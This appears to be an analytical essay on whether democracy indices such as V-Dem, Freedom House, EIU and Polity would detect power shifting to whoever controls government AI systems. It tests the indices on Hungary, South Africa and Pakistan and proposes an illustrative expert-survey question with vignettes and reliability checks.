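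Disclosure laws would help raters under either method. EIU credited Senegal's improvement in 2025 partly to new laws that protect whistleblowers and give the public access to information held by the state and by "private bodies performing public functions". A company that handled a tax authority's casework would seem to qualify. Where such a law exists and the company obeys it, an expert could ask for the contract instead of waiting for a leak.

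### Whether damage to rights would reveal the shift

One objection is that the indices do not need a question about AI, because they already measure the harm that unchecked power does. On this view, people who gain power eventually use it. A president with obedient police will close a newspaper, or a company with a veto will want a troublesome journalist silenced. Freedom of expression would then fall, and the EDI with it.

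EIU's data offer some support. Many of the countries whose total scores fell furthest between 2011 and 2025 had large falls in at least three of its five categories, and EIU concludes that damage to one part of a fragile system spreads to the others. But the pattern is partly arithmetic, because the total is an average of the five categories. A country that lost 2 points in one category and none elsewhere would fall by only 0.4 overall, so countries where the damage did not spread are unlikely to be among those that fell furthest.

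The objection is strongest for AI that obeys the executive, since the main reason to fear that shift is what the executive might order. It is weaker for a company's veto, because the company wants to block certain laws and has nobody to silence if hardly anyone knows about the veto. It is weakest where officials merely sign what AI decides, because no one may be trying to hold on to power.

Even where the objection is right, the warning comes late. Suppose the company in the earlier example gains its veto in early 2027. In 2031, newspapers begin to investigate, the government punishes them, and the freedom of expression score falls from 0.90 to 0.70. The EDI, unchanged until then, drops by 0.11, enough to count as an episode of autocratization. V-Dem publishes the figure in March 2032, about five years after the company gained its veto.

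Whether five years is too long depends on the case. If voters learned of the company's veto in 2032, they could still elect a government willing to pay for a new supplier, though the officials who knew how to do the work without AI might have retired by then. A warning that arrived with a president's first unlawful order would be too late. When the state needs its citizens less, the damage might come through neglect instead of repression. V-Dem's Egalitarian Democracy Index includes equality in health and education, so it could register clinics and schools getting worse for the poor, but only after the decline had happened.

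A late alarm could also point to the wrong problem. In the data, a fall in freedom of expression caused by a company's veto looks like any other attack on the press, so the natural remedy is to protect the press. If a new government did so and freedom of expression returned to 0.90, the EDI would return to 0.83 even if the company kept its veto.

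## Testing the indices on past shifts of informal power

Even without AI, power has shifted many times while formal institutions stayed the same. Courts, inquiries and leaks have documented three such cases in detail. In Hungary, the governing party gained control of much of the media, the courts and business after 2010. In South Africa, a family of businessmen influenced appointments and contracts under President Jacob Zuma (2009–2018). In Pakistan, elected governments returned in 2008, but the army kept making decisions that belong to the cabinet.

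| Index | Hungary | South Africa | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI | 0.77 (2009), 0.32 (2025) | 0.63 (2025), no significant change since 2015 | 0.18 (2025), significantly lower than in 2015 |
| Freedom House | Free to 2017, Partly Free from 2018 | Free throughout | Not Free (2007), Partly Free (2008 to 2018) |
| EIU | 7.44 (2008), 7.21 (2010), 6.63 (2018), 6.58 (2025) | 7.91 (2008), 7.79 (2010), 7.24 (2018), 7.16 (2025) | 3.92 (2006), 4.46 (2008), 4.17 (2018), 2.44 (2025) |
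| Polity | +10 every year to 2018 | +9 every year to 2018 | +5 (2008), +7 (2013 to 2018) |

Polity did not lower the score of any of the three countries, and it raised Pakistan's.

### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in April 2010. *The Autocracy Playbook* (Saravakos, 2026) gives dates for what followed. Parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011, after about nine days of debate. That year it also restructured the courts and passed an electoral law that gave Fidesz two thirds of the seats in 2014 with about 44.5% of the vote. The takeover of the media relied more on private deals. The government moved state advertising to loyal outlets, and businessmen close to Fidesz bought other outlets. In October 2016 the largest daily newspaper closed without warning. On one day in November 2018, the owners of about 476 pro-government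 outlets donated them to one foundation.

Saravakos, who is a V-Dem expert for Greece and Cyprus, finds that Hungary's LDI fell fastest between 2010 and 2014, when Fidesz rewrote the laws, which anyone could read. The index fell more slowly during the later deals over newspapers and television stations. This fits the suspicion that experts respond more to public acts than to private ones, though some of the media changes also happened between 2010 and 2014.

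No single indicator was clearly the first warning sign. The V-Dem Institute's *Democratic Declines in Hungary* found that the fairness of elections, the autonomy of opposition parties and government attacks on the judiciary all worsened after Orbán took office. Freedom of expression fell from 0.95 in 2009 to 0.50 in 2023, one of the largest declines. Suffrage and elected officials, the two components that depend mostly on formal rules, hardly changed.

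The LDI fell so far mainly because Fidesz damaged the press, civil society and elections as well as the courts. Hungary's 2025 scores are 0.42 for the EDI and 0.67 for the liberal component. The 2009 LDI of 0.77 implies values of roughly 0.84 and 0.92. Putting these into the LDI formula gives a rough idea of how much each part contributed:

| What changes from 2009 to 2025 | LDI | Fall |
|---|---|---|
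| Only the liberal component | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Only the EDI | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.45 |

If Orbán had weakened the courts and parliament as much as he did but left journalists and elections alone, Hungary's LDI would have fallen about a third as much as it did, and its EDI would not have fallen at all.

Freedom House changed Hungary's label from Free to Partly Free for 2018, citing restrictions that Fidesz had imposed since 2010. The label therefore changed eight years after the shift began. Hungary's score had already been falling, and it had lost 20 points by the time the label changed, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site reporting on a Cato Institute study. The exact year of the change means little, because Hungary was close to the boundary. In a later edition, Freedom House's *Hungary* gave the country 27 of 40 points for political rights and 43 of 60 for civil liberties.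 One more point for civil liberties would have made it Free again.

After 2010, EIU's score for Hungary took two years to fall by 0.2 points, as much as EIU cut the US score in 2025. By 2018 Hungary had lost 0.58 points, or 6% of the scale, and EIU still classed it as a flawed democracy. A reader in 2012 could also have seen the fall as the continuation of an older trend, because the score had already dropped by 0.32 points between 2006 and 2010.

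Polity kept Hungary at its top score of +10 through 2018. By then, *An externally constrained hybrid regime* (Bozóki and Hegedűs 2018) already classed the country as a mixture of democracy and autocracy. Hungary probably kept the +10 because Orbán always needed parliament's support to stay in office, which Polity counts as a strong limit. But he controlled two thirds of parliament for most of the period, so this requirement did little to limit him.

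### Scores at the time and scores revised later

V-Dem's current data show a steep fall in Hungary's scores from 2010, but those scores were not available in 2011. V-Dem had not yet published a dataset when Fidesz took office, and its first annual Democracy Report came out in 2017. An early V-Dem Institute country report on Hungary has figures up to 2012, so experts had rated the first years of the takeover fairly soon afterwards, but after the main laws had passed.

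Hindsight could have affected the ratings. The Cato study puts Hungary's LDI at 0.65 for 2010, which would mean over a quarter of the fall happened before the new constitution. Experts may have rated 2010 lower because they knew what came next. But Hvylya does not give the V-Dem release for the figure, so the comparison with 0.77 for 2009 is rough.

Later revisions to the data explain little of Hungary's decline. The V-Dem Institute (2020) gave Hungary an LDI of 0.76 for 2009 and 0.40 for 2019. The current release gives 0.77 for 2009, and most of the decline it shows was already in the older data.

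V-Dem's regime label changed late, as Freedom House's did. The V-Dem Institute's *Rising Anti-Pluralism in Hungary’s Fidesz Party* describes Hungary as an electoral autocracy by 2019, nine years after Fidesz took office. Sustainable Governance Indicators, a separate expert assessment, also describes a change from full democracy to electoral autocracy under Orbán. Because the two agree, they are less likely to be wrong about the direction of the change, but their agreement does not help establish when it happened.

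Delay is easier to measure with EIU's scores because EIU does not recalculate earlier years. The Budapest Business Journal reported Hungary's scores as 6.72 for 2016 and 6.64 for 2017 when they came out, and EIU's series has the same figures today. Readers at the time therefore experienced EIU's two-year delay, whereas V-Dem's apparently faster response is partly the result of recalculating earlier scores.

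### Hungary's 2026 election

In Hungary's election on 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53% of the party vote, against 39% for Fidesz, and took 141 of the 199 seats. The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels’ False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) argues that the result disproves the claim that Orbán had turned the country into an autocracy. Lawfare argues that it is wrong to conclude that Hungary's democracy simply worked. Végh's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) takes the result as evidence that a well-organised opposition can beat an electoral autocracy within the system the regime built to protect itself.

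The result refutes the claim that Orbán could not lose. It is consistent with V-Dem's label of electoral autocracy, because an unpopular government can lose an unfair election if the opposition's lead is large enough. The lead of more than 14 points does not show how large the unfair advantage was, because nobody knows what the lead would have been with a balanced press.

The election supports part of Polity's +10 score because it showed that voters could replace the prime minister. But it is not evidence that anyone limited Orbán's power between elections, and up to four of the ten points are for such limits.

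The aftermath of the vote is more relevant to informal power, because losing office did not immediately undo what Fidesz had built. Fidesz had written many of its policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. Tisza has eight seats more than it needs for this. With nine fewer, it would have governed under its opponents' rules on dozens of subjects. Even with that majority, the new government was still trying to uproot the old system five months after the election, with energy but also with stumbles, according to *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers 2026).

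Hungary's score could recover faster than its institutions. V-Dem's experts will rate the April election for the release due in March 2027. Since 264 days of 2026 fall on or after election day, nearly three quarters of any improvement in the clean elections component would count towards the 2026 score, even if the same people still owned most of the media. The release will also show whether experts have raised their ratings of the 2022 election now that Orbán has lost. If they have, they will have changed their view of that election because of a result nobody knew at the time.

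### South Africa under Zuma

The Gupta brothers, whose businesses included mining, computing and a newspaper, were close to Zuma. The Zondo commission, a judicial inquiry that heard more than 300 witnesses, concluded in 2022 that they had captured parts of the state with his help. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing. Themba Maseko, then head of government communications, testified that one of the brothers pressed him in 2010 to steer state advertising to the family's newspaper. Maseko lost his post a few months later. Mcebisi Jonas, a deputy finance minister, testified that a brother offered him the post of finance minister and 600 million rand in October 2015.

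The influence was therefore under way by 2010, but the strongest evidence came out much later. Jonas spoke publicly in March 2016, the country's ombudsman published a report that November, and journalists published a large collection of leaked emails in 2017.

EIU's score for South Africa stayed at 7.79 from 2010 to 2012 and rose to 7.90 in 2013. It first fell more than 0.2 below its 2010 level in 2015, a delay of five years. By 2018 it had fallen 0.55 from 2010, almost as much as Hungary's. The Guptas may not have caused the fall, since the total does not show which answers changed, and in the same years police massacred striking miners and fights broke out in parliament. The score also did not recover after Zuma resigned in February 2018. It was still 7.24 in 2019 and fell to 7.05 in 2020.

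Freedom House rated South Africa Free throughout, and Polity kept it at +9. In the appendix to their report, Nord and colleagues record no significant change in the LDI between 2015, when the Guptas' influence was near its height, and 2025. Because the standard deviation is 0.059, a real change of 0.1 could easily go undetected. The LDI was also unlikely to change much because it has no indicator for corruption in government or for private influence over appointments.

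Most of the institutions that the LDI measures were working well. In March 2016, South Africa's highest court ruled that Zuma had failed to uphold the constitution when he ignored an order to repay public money spent on his home. The press published the leaked emails, and Zuma's party lost control of several large cities in free local elections. The high LDI reflected the state of the courts, the press and the elections, but it was a poor guide to who was running the state-owned companies.

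Of the three countries, South Africa most resembles a state that depends on a company's AI. Its LDI scores are consistent with the prediction from the question-by-question check that the index would not register a private company's hold over ministers. Freedom House did worse than the check suggested. Its questions about corruption and outside influence fit the case well, but any points South Africa lost on them were too few to change its label.

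### Pakistan under elected governments

Pakistan can be used to check for the opposite mistake, which is scoring a formal handover as if all power had changed hands. The army gave up formal control in 2008, so the country's scores should have risen, but only to the extent that civilians actually took over.

Several public events showed that Pakistan's army could prevail over the elected government. In July 2008, the new government put the main military intelligence agency under the interior ministry, then backed down within a day. In April 2017, the army's spokesman announced on Twitter that it had "rejected" an order from the prime minister's office about a leak to a newspaper. In February 2019, the Supreme Court told the armed forces to punish members who had meddled in politics. In November 2022, the army chief, Qamar Javed Bajwa, said that the army had interfered in politics unconstitutionally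 for decades and had decided in 2021 to stop.

Pakistan's Polity score rose to +7 by 2013, just above the threshold for a democracy. Polity's manual suggests a lower score, because a civilian government that follows the army's demands belongs in the third category of limits on the executive, which is worth −1. The other components add up to at most +6, so a country in that category cannot score above +5. The coders must therefore have judged that Pakistan's governments did not follow the army's demands, or have given more weight to the new constitutional rules than to the army's behaviour.

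EIU and Freedom House were more cautious. EIU's score for Pakistan peaked at 4.64 in 2013 and 2014, which made it a hybrid regime, and Freedom House rated it Partly Free. These low ratings could reflect the army's influence, but they could also reflect militant violence and the persecution of religious minorities, so they do not prove that raters had taken the army into account.

EIU's score for Pakistan fell sharply only when the conflict became open. It dropped by 0.88 in 2023, after the authorities arrested the former prime minister Imran Khan and thousands of his supporters and sent some civilians to military courts. By 2025 it had fallen by another 0.81. In November of that year, parliament amended the constitution to put the army chief above the other services and give him lifelong immunity from prosecution, which made part of the army's power formal.

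The delay is hard to quantify because the army never lost this power. But EIU's score stayed between 4.13 and 4.64 from 2008 to 2022, while newspapers reported the army's vetoes, and then fell by 1.69 points in three years of arrests and trials. The damage to rights changed the score far more than the veto had.

### People who could refuse, leak or testify

Pakistan's case suggests that raters may not lower a country's score even when they know about informal power. Everyone who followed Pakistan's politics knew about the army's role, and Polity still gave the country +7. If a ministry's dependence on an AI company became equally well known, raters might treat it as an ordinary feature of the country and wait for an arrest or a closed newspaper before changing the score.

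Hungary is closest to the case in which obedient AI replaces officials, because Fidesz put loyal people into posts whose holders could have refused its requests. But loyal people can change their minds. Magyar, who had moved in Fidesz circles for years and had been married to a justice minister, broke with the party in February 2024. He then published a recording about interference in a corruption case and stood for election against Fidesz. In South Africa, Maseko and Jonas refused requests and later testified, and someone copied the Guptas' emails. An AI system that followed instructions would not turn against its owner in these ways.

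Leaks are also less likely when fewer people are involved. Suppose that each insider has a 2% chance of talking in any year, independently of the others. With 300 insiders, the chance that nobody talks for a year is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. With 10 insiders, it is about 82% for one year and 36% for five years. If AI let a president or a company do with 10 people what once took 300, leaks and testimony like those used to date these three cases might come much later or never.

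Software can also leave better evidence than people do. A system may log every instruction it receives, while a minister's memory of a private meeting can be disputed. An engineer at the supplier could leak the log, or a court could order the supplier to hand it over. The log helps only if somebody outside the group in control knows it exists and can get it before anyone deletes it.

The indices would probably take longer to detect a shift driven by AI than they took in these cases, even apart from the smaller number of witnesses. All three shifts are on record because somebody eventually exposed them or because those in power acted openly. This comparison cannot include shifts that stayed hidden, which the indices may have missed for decades.

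## Adding survey questions about AI and control of government

V-Dem's surveys have no obvious place for an expert to record that a ministry cannot overrule its AI supplier. V-Dem could add a question about this. It has extended its data collection before, with a survey on online politics and a project on the Covid-19 pandemic, which show how quickly new questions can produce ratings and how much checking those ratings get.

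### Two precedents

The Digital Society Survey covers subjects such as online censorship, disinformation and government monitoring of social media. According to the Digital Society Project's *The Project*, the group behind the survey started in 2018 and put 35 questions to V-Dem's experts. V-Dem published the first ratings in April 2019. V-Dem's original questions had taken much longer to develop. Scholars began drafting them in 2009, and in 2011 V-Dem tested them in 12 countries, one easy and one difficult in each of six regions. *Organization and Management* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team then changed or dropped the weakest questions. The Digital Society Project could move faster because V-Dem already had the experts, the survey software and the measurement model.

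*Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) includes some questions that distinguish what a government can do from what it does. One is about what share of internet connections the government could shut down if it chose to, and another is about how often it does so. Questions about AI need the same distinction, because a president could control the police's AI for years before misusing it.

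Validation came about six years after the first release, in *Measuring online political activity* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the data to other researchers. The Digital Society Project describes the article as an overview with some validation. The codebook warns that the measurement model had trouble producing stable estimates for two questions in the latest release.

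The Pandemic Backsliding Project was much quicker. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project rated 144 countries on seven types of violation, such as emergency measures with no end date, police brutality and official disinformation about the virus. It scored each type from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The project published its sources and reasons, so outsiders can recheck its scores, and it revised its scores for earlier periods when new information came out.

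| | Digital Society Survey | Pandemic project |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | V-Dem's country experts | Trained research assistants; experts or the authors review the main entries |
| First ratings | About a year after the project began | By July 2020, for March to June 2020 |
| Updates | Yearly | Roughly every quarter, up to June 2021 |
| Published evidence | Ratings only | Sources and reasons |
| Part of the EDI or LDI | No | No |

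Working quickly can make an index's scores harder to compare over time. In October 2020, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* (2020) introduced a new version of the index that included disinformation, which raised the number of types of violation from six to seven. If the index is the total divided by the maximum possible, the score of a country with only one severe violation fell from 3/18 (0.17) to 3/21 (0.14) without any change in its behaviour.

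The pandemic method also worked because governments publish emergency decrees. They do not always publish their contracts with AI suppliers, so research assistants alone could not apply the method to AI.

### AI questions proposed so far

The 2026 codebook of the Digital Society Survey lists no question about AI, although the survey would be a natural place for one. Recent proposals are for separate measures.

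In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues scored 27 countries on their exposure to democratic decline that AI makes worse. They combined 29 indicators about AI with 88 about the health of democracy. Denmark scored best (86.2) and China worst (28.6). Because the index measures exposure, a low score does not show that power has shifted. The index also leaves out AI inside the executive branch, a risk that Snell and colleagues consider hard to turn into indicators because it depends on how a government deploys a system. Country experts might be able to help, since they can judge how a particular government uses its systems.

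*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes an index of how far the people affected by AI can shape its objectives, data, safeguards and use. This is close to measuring who can change a system, but it concerns the governance of AI, not the government of a country. *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* (Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, 2025) describes a planned survey of about 3,500 Australians, mostly about AI-generated content in elections. A public survey can measure trust in elections, but few respondents could know who controls a ministry's software.

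### An illustrative question

The following question is only an illustration, and no index uses it.

**Question:** Who can, in practice, change or stop the AI systems that carry out government decisions?

**Clarification:** This question covers AI systems whose output takes effect unless a person intervenes, in areas such as tax, benefits, policing and defence. The *controller* is whoever gives a system its instructions, such as the president's office, a ministry or a supplier. *Outside bodies* are ministers, courts, legislatures and watchdogs that do not answer to the controller. The rating should reflect what these bodies could do if the controller objected, whether or not they have ever tried. The number of AI systems in use should not affect the answer.

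- 0: Only the controller, or nobody. Outside bodies cannot get any important system changed or stopped.
- 1: Almost only the controller. Outside bodies can get mistakes in individual cases corrected, but cannot change how any important system works.
- 2: Outside bodies can change or stop some important systems, but not others.
- 3: Outside bodies can change or stop most important systems, though sometimes only after long delays or at great cost.
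- 4: Outside bodies can change or stop any important system promptly, and the government could carry on its work without it.

A country would score 0 if the president's office ran the police's AI and no court could stop it, if a supplier could defy every minister, or if nobody understood the systems well enough to change them. A second question would distinguish these cases by asking who controls the systems: the head of government's office, a ministry, the security services, a domestic company, a foreign company, or nobody in practice. Neither question would detect a state that has less need for its citizens' work and taxes, because that does not depend on who controls the systems.

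Experts on countries without such systems would skip both questions. In the Digital Society Survey, experts similarly skip a question about the content of privacy law if the country has no such law.

Two vignettes would help compare the experts' standards. The first lies near the boundary between 1 and 2, and the second near the boundary between 3 and 4.

*Country A.* One company's AI system calculates most people's taxes. People who appeal usually get mistakes corrected. The finance minister has twice ordered the company to change how the system works, and the company refused both times. The ministry no longer has enough staff to calculate taxes itself. Last year, a court made the welfare ministry switch off a smaller system that screened benefit claims.

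*Country B.* AI systems direct police patrols, calculate taxes and decide benefit claims. The president's office writes their instructions. A legislative committee can read the instructions and has twice had them changed against the president's wishes, each time within three months. Courts can order any system switched off, and the government has enough trained staff to do the work without it, though more slowly.

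Country B uses more AI than Country A but should get a higher rating. If many experts rate Country A higher, they are probably treating the use of AI as harmful in itself, and the question needs rewording.

### Who could answer, and how often

Auditors of government software, lawyers who have challenged automated decisions, former procurement officials, and academics or journalists who follow public administration would be better candidates to answer questions about AI and control of government than V-Dem's experts on legislatures and courts. The Digital Society Project similarly plans to recruit specialists in cybersecurity and online regulation for its own survey.

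The people who know most are often the least independent. Coppedge and colleagues say V-Dem avoids experts who depend on powerful actors for money, which would rule out the supplier's staff. Former employees might qualify, but confidentiality agreements could stop them from using what they know.

Surveying five experts in each of 179 countries would require 895 people, and some small countries may not have five suitable experts. V-Dem usually recruits seven or more per country for each survey because some drop out, so a trial in 12 countries, like the one in 2011, would need about 84 recruits. The trial would let V-Dem check whether the question works before paying to survey the remaining countries.

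The experts need to answer these questions only once a year, because contracts and staffing usually change slowly. Research assistants could also compile a public record every quarter, as they did during the pandemic, listing new contracts, audits, court orders against AI systems and disputes with suppliers. Readers could use it to spot warning signs between the yearly ratings. If the experts rated each country before seeing the record, it would also be a separate check on their answers.

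### Checking the ratings

One test of agreement is how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between countries and how much from differences between experts on the same country. If *r* is the share that comes from differences between countries, the reliability of an average of *n* experts is:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With five experts and *r* = 0.5, the reliability is 0.83, which is high enough to be useful. With *r* = 0.2 it is only 0.56, and V-Dem would do better to rewrite the question than to publish the answers. The formula overstates the question's reliability if experts in some countries are stricter than in others, so the trial should also compare how experts in different countries rate the two vignettes.

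Experts who know only the official rules could all agree that the minister is in charge and be wrong. A stricter test is to compare their ratings with cases in which somebody tried to change or stop an AI system. If a country's courts ordered ministries to switch off five AI systems and the ministries switched off only one, a rating of 4 is wrong even if every expert chose it.

### What could go wrong

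The most serious problem is that experts generally cannot examine a government's AI contracts and systems. They will tend to rely on the law instead, which usually gives ministers control, so the first ratings would probably be too high. The survey should therefore offer "cannot judge" as an answer and ask experts whether they relied on a contract, an audit, a court case, interviews or a general impression. V-Dem could then publish the share of experts who could not judge. Governments with the most to hide may have the most missing ratings, in which case a world average based on the remaining countries would look too good.

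The opposite mistake is to count every use of AI as a loss of democracy. The pandemic project faced the same risk with emergency powers. Edgell and colleagues counted a lockdown as a violation only if it was, for example, discriminatory or had no time limit, and they did not count postponed elections at all. They could base these rules on a human rights treaty that 173 states had ratified. Survey designers asking about AI would have to rely more on the wording of the question and its vignettes.

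A new question would also have no earlier ratings to compare with. The Digital Society Survey covers the years since 2000, and experts could rate AI systems back to about 2015 in the same way, but they would be relying on memory and would know what happened next. If V-Dem first asked the question for 2027, it would publish the answers in March 2028. The first year-to-year change based on ratings made at the time would appear in March 2029.

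Even a good question may be dropped from a survey. For the 2025 release, V-Dem did not update its survey on political regimes, which includes the question about which groups a regime depends on to stay in power. It brought the survey back in 2026. Funding can also create a conflict of interest. Facebook paid for the first round of the Digital Society Survey, and an AI company that paid for a question about governments' dependence on AI companies would have an even more direct interest in the answers.

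### Whether to change the core index

A new question does not affect the LDI unless V-Dem adds it to the formula, so anyone who reads only the LDI would miss a fall in the new rating.

Suppose V-Dem converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and made them a fourth part of the LDI's liberal component. The democracy in the earlier worked example has an LDI of 0.74 and scores 0.90 on each of the three existing parts. If its score for control of AI systems fell from 0.90 to 0.40, its LDI would fall by about 0.08, enough to count as a decline.

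But if the country's first score on the new part were 0.70, the new formula alone would lower the LDI by 0.03. V-Dem would also need a value for every earlier year. If it gave those years a perfect score because there were no AI systems to control, the LDI would fall by almost 0.05 when AI arrived, even if nobody had lost power.

The best argument for keeping V-Dem's core index stable is that researchers use it to compare 2025 with 1975 or 1900. Coppedge and colleagues require indicators to be measurable across countries and time, and a question about AI has no meaningful answer for 1950. The question would also be untested, and critics could accuse V-Dem of changing its formula to produce a decline. Adding it could also count the same change twice, since experts who see a legislature lose control of the government's software may already lower their ratings of legislative oversight.

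The argument for change starts from V-Dem's own definition of electoral democracy, which requires elected officials to hold power in practice. An index that omits this condition can stop measuring the same thing even if its formula stays the same for decades, so its scores for 2015 and 2030 might not be truly comparable.

A question that does not mention AI would avoid much of the objection about history. It could ask how far people outside elected office can block or reverse the government's decisions. Experts could answer it for Pakistan's army in 2008, the Gupta brothers in 2015 or an AI supplier in 2030, and for most countries back to 1900, so it suits the core index better than the question about AI. Researchers would still need the AI question outside the index, because the broader question would not cover a president who gains power through software that carries out orders.

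V-Dem could publish an experimental version of the LDI next to the official one instead of choosing a single formula immediately. It already publishes five democracy indices because people disagree about what democracy is. The decision would presumably fall to its five principal investigators, its highest decision-making body. Steven Wilson, who has directed the V-Dem Institute since February 2026, has added a survey before, having co-written the Digital Society Survey's codebook with three others. The official formula should change only after the broader question has passed a trial and experts have rated the past as well as the present. V-Dem should then recalculate the scores for every year with the new formula and keep publishing the old series, so that readers can see how much of any fall comes from the change in formula.
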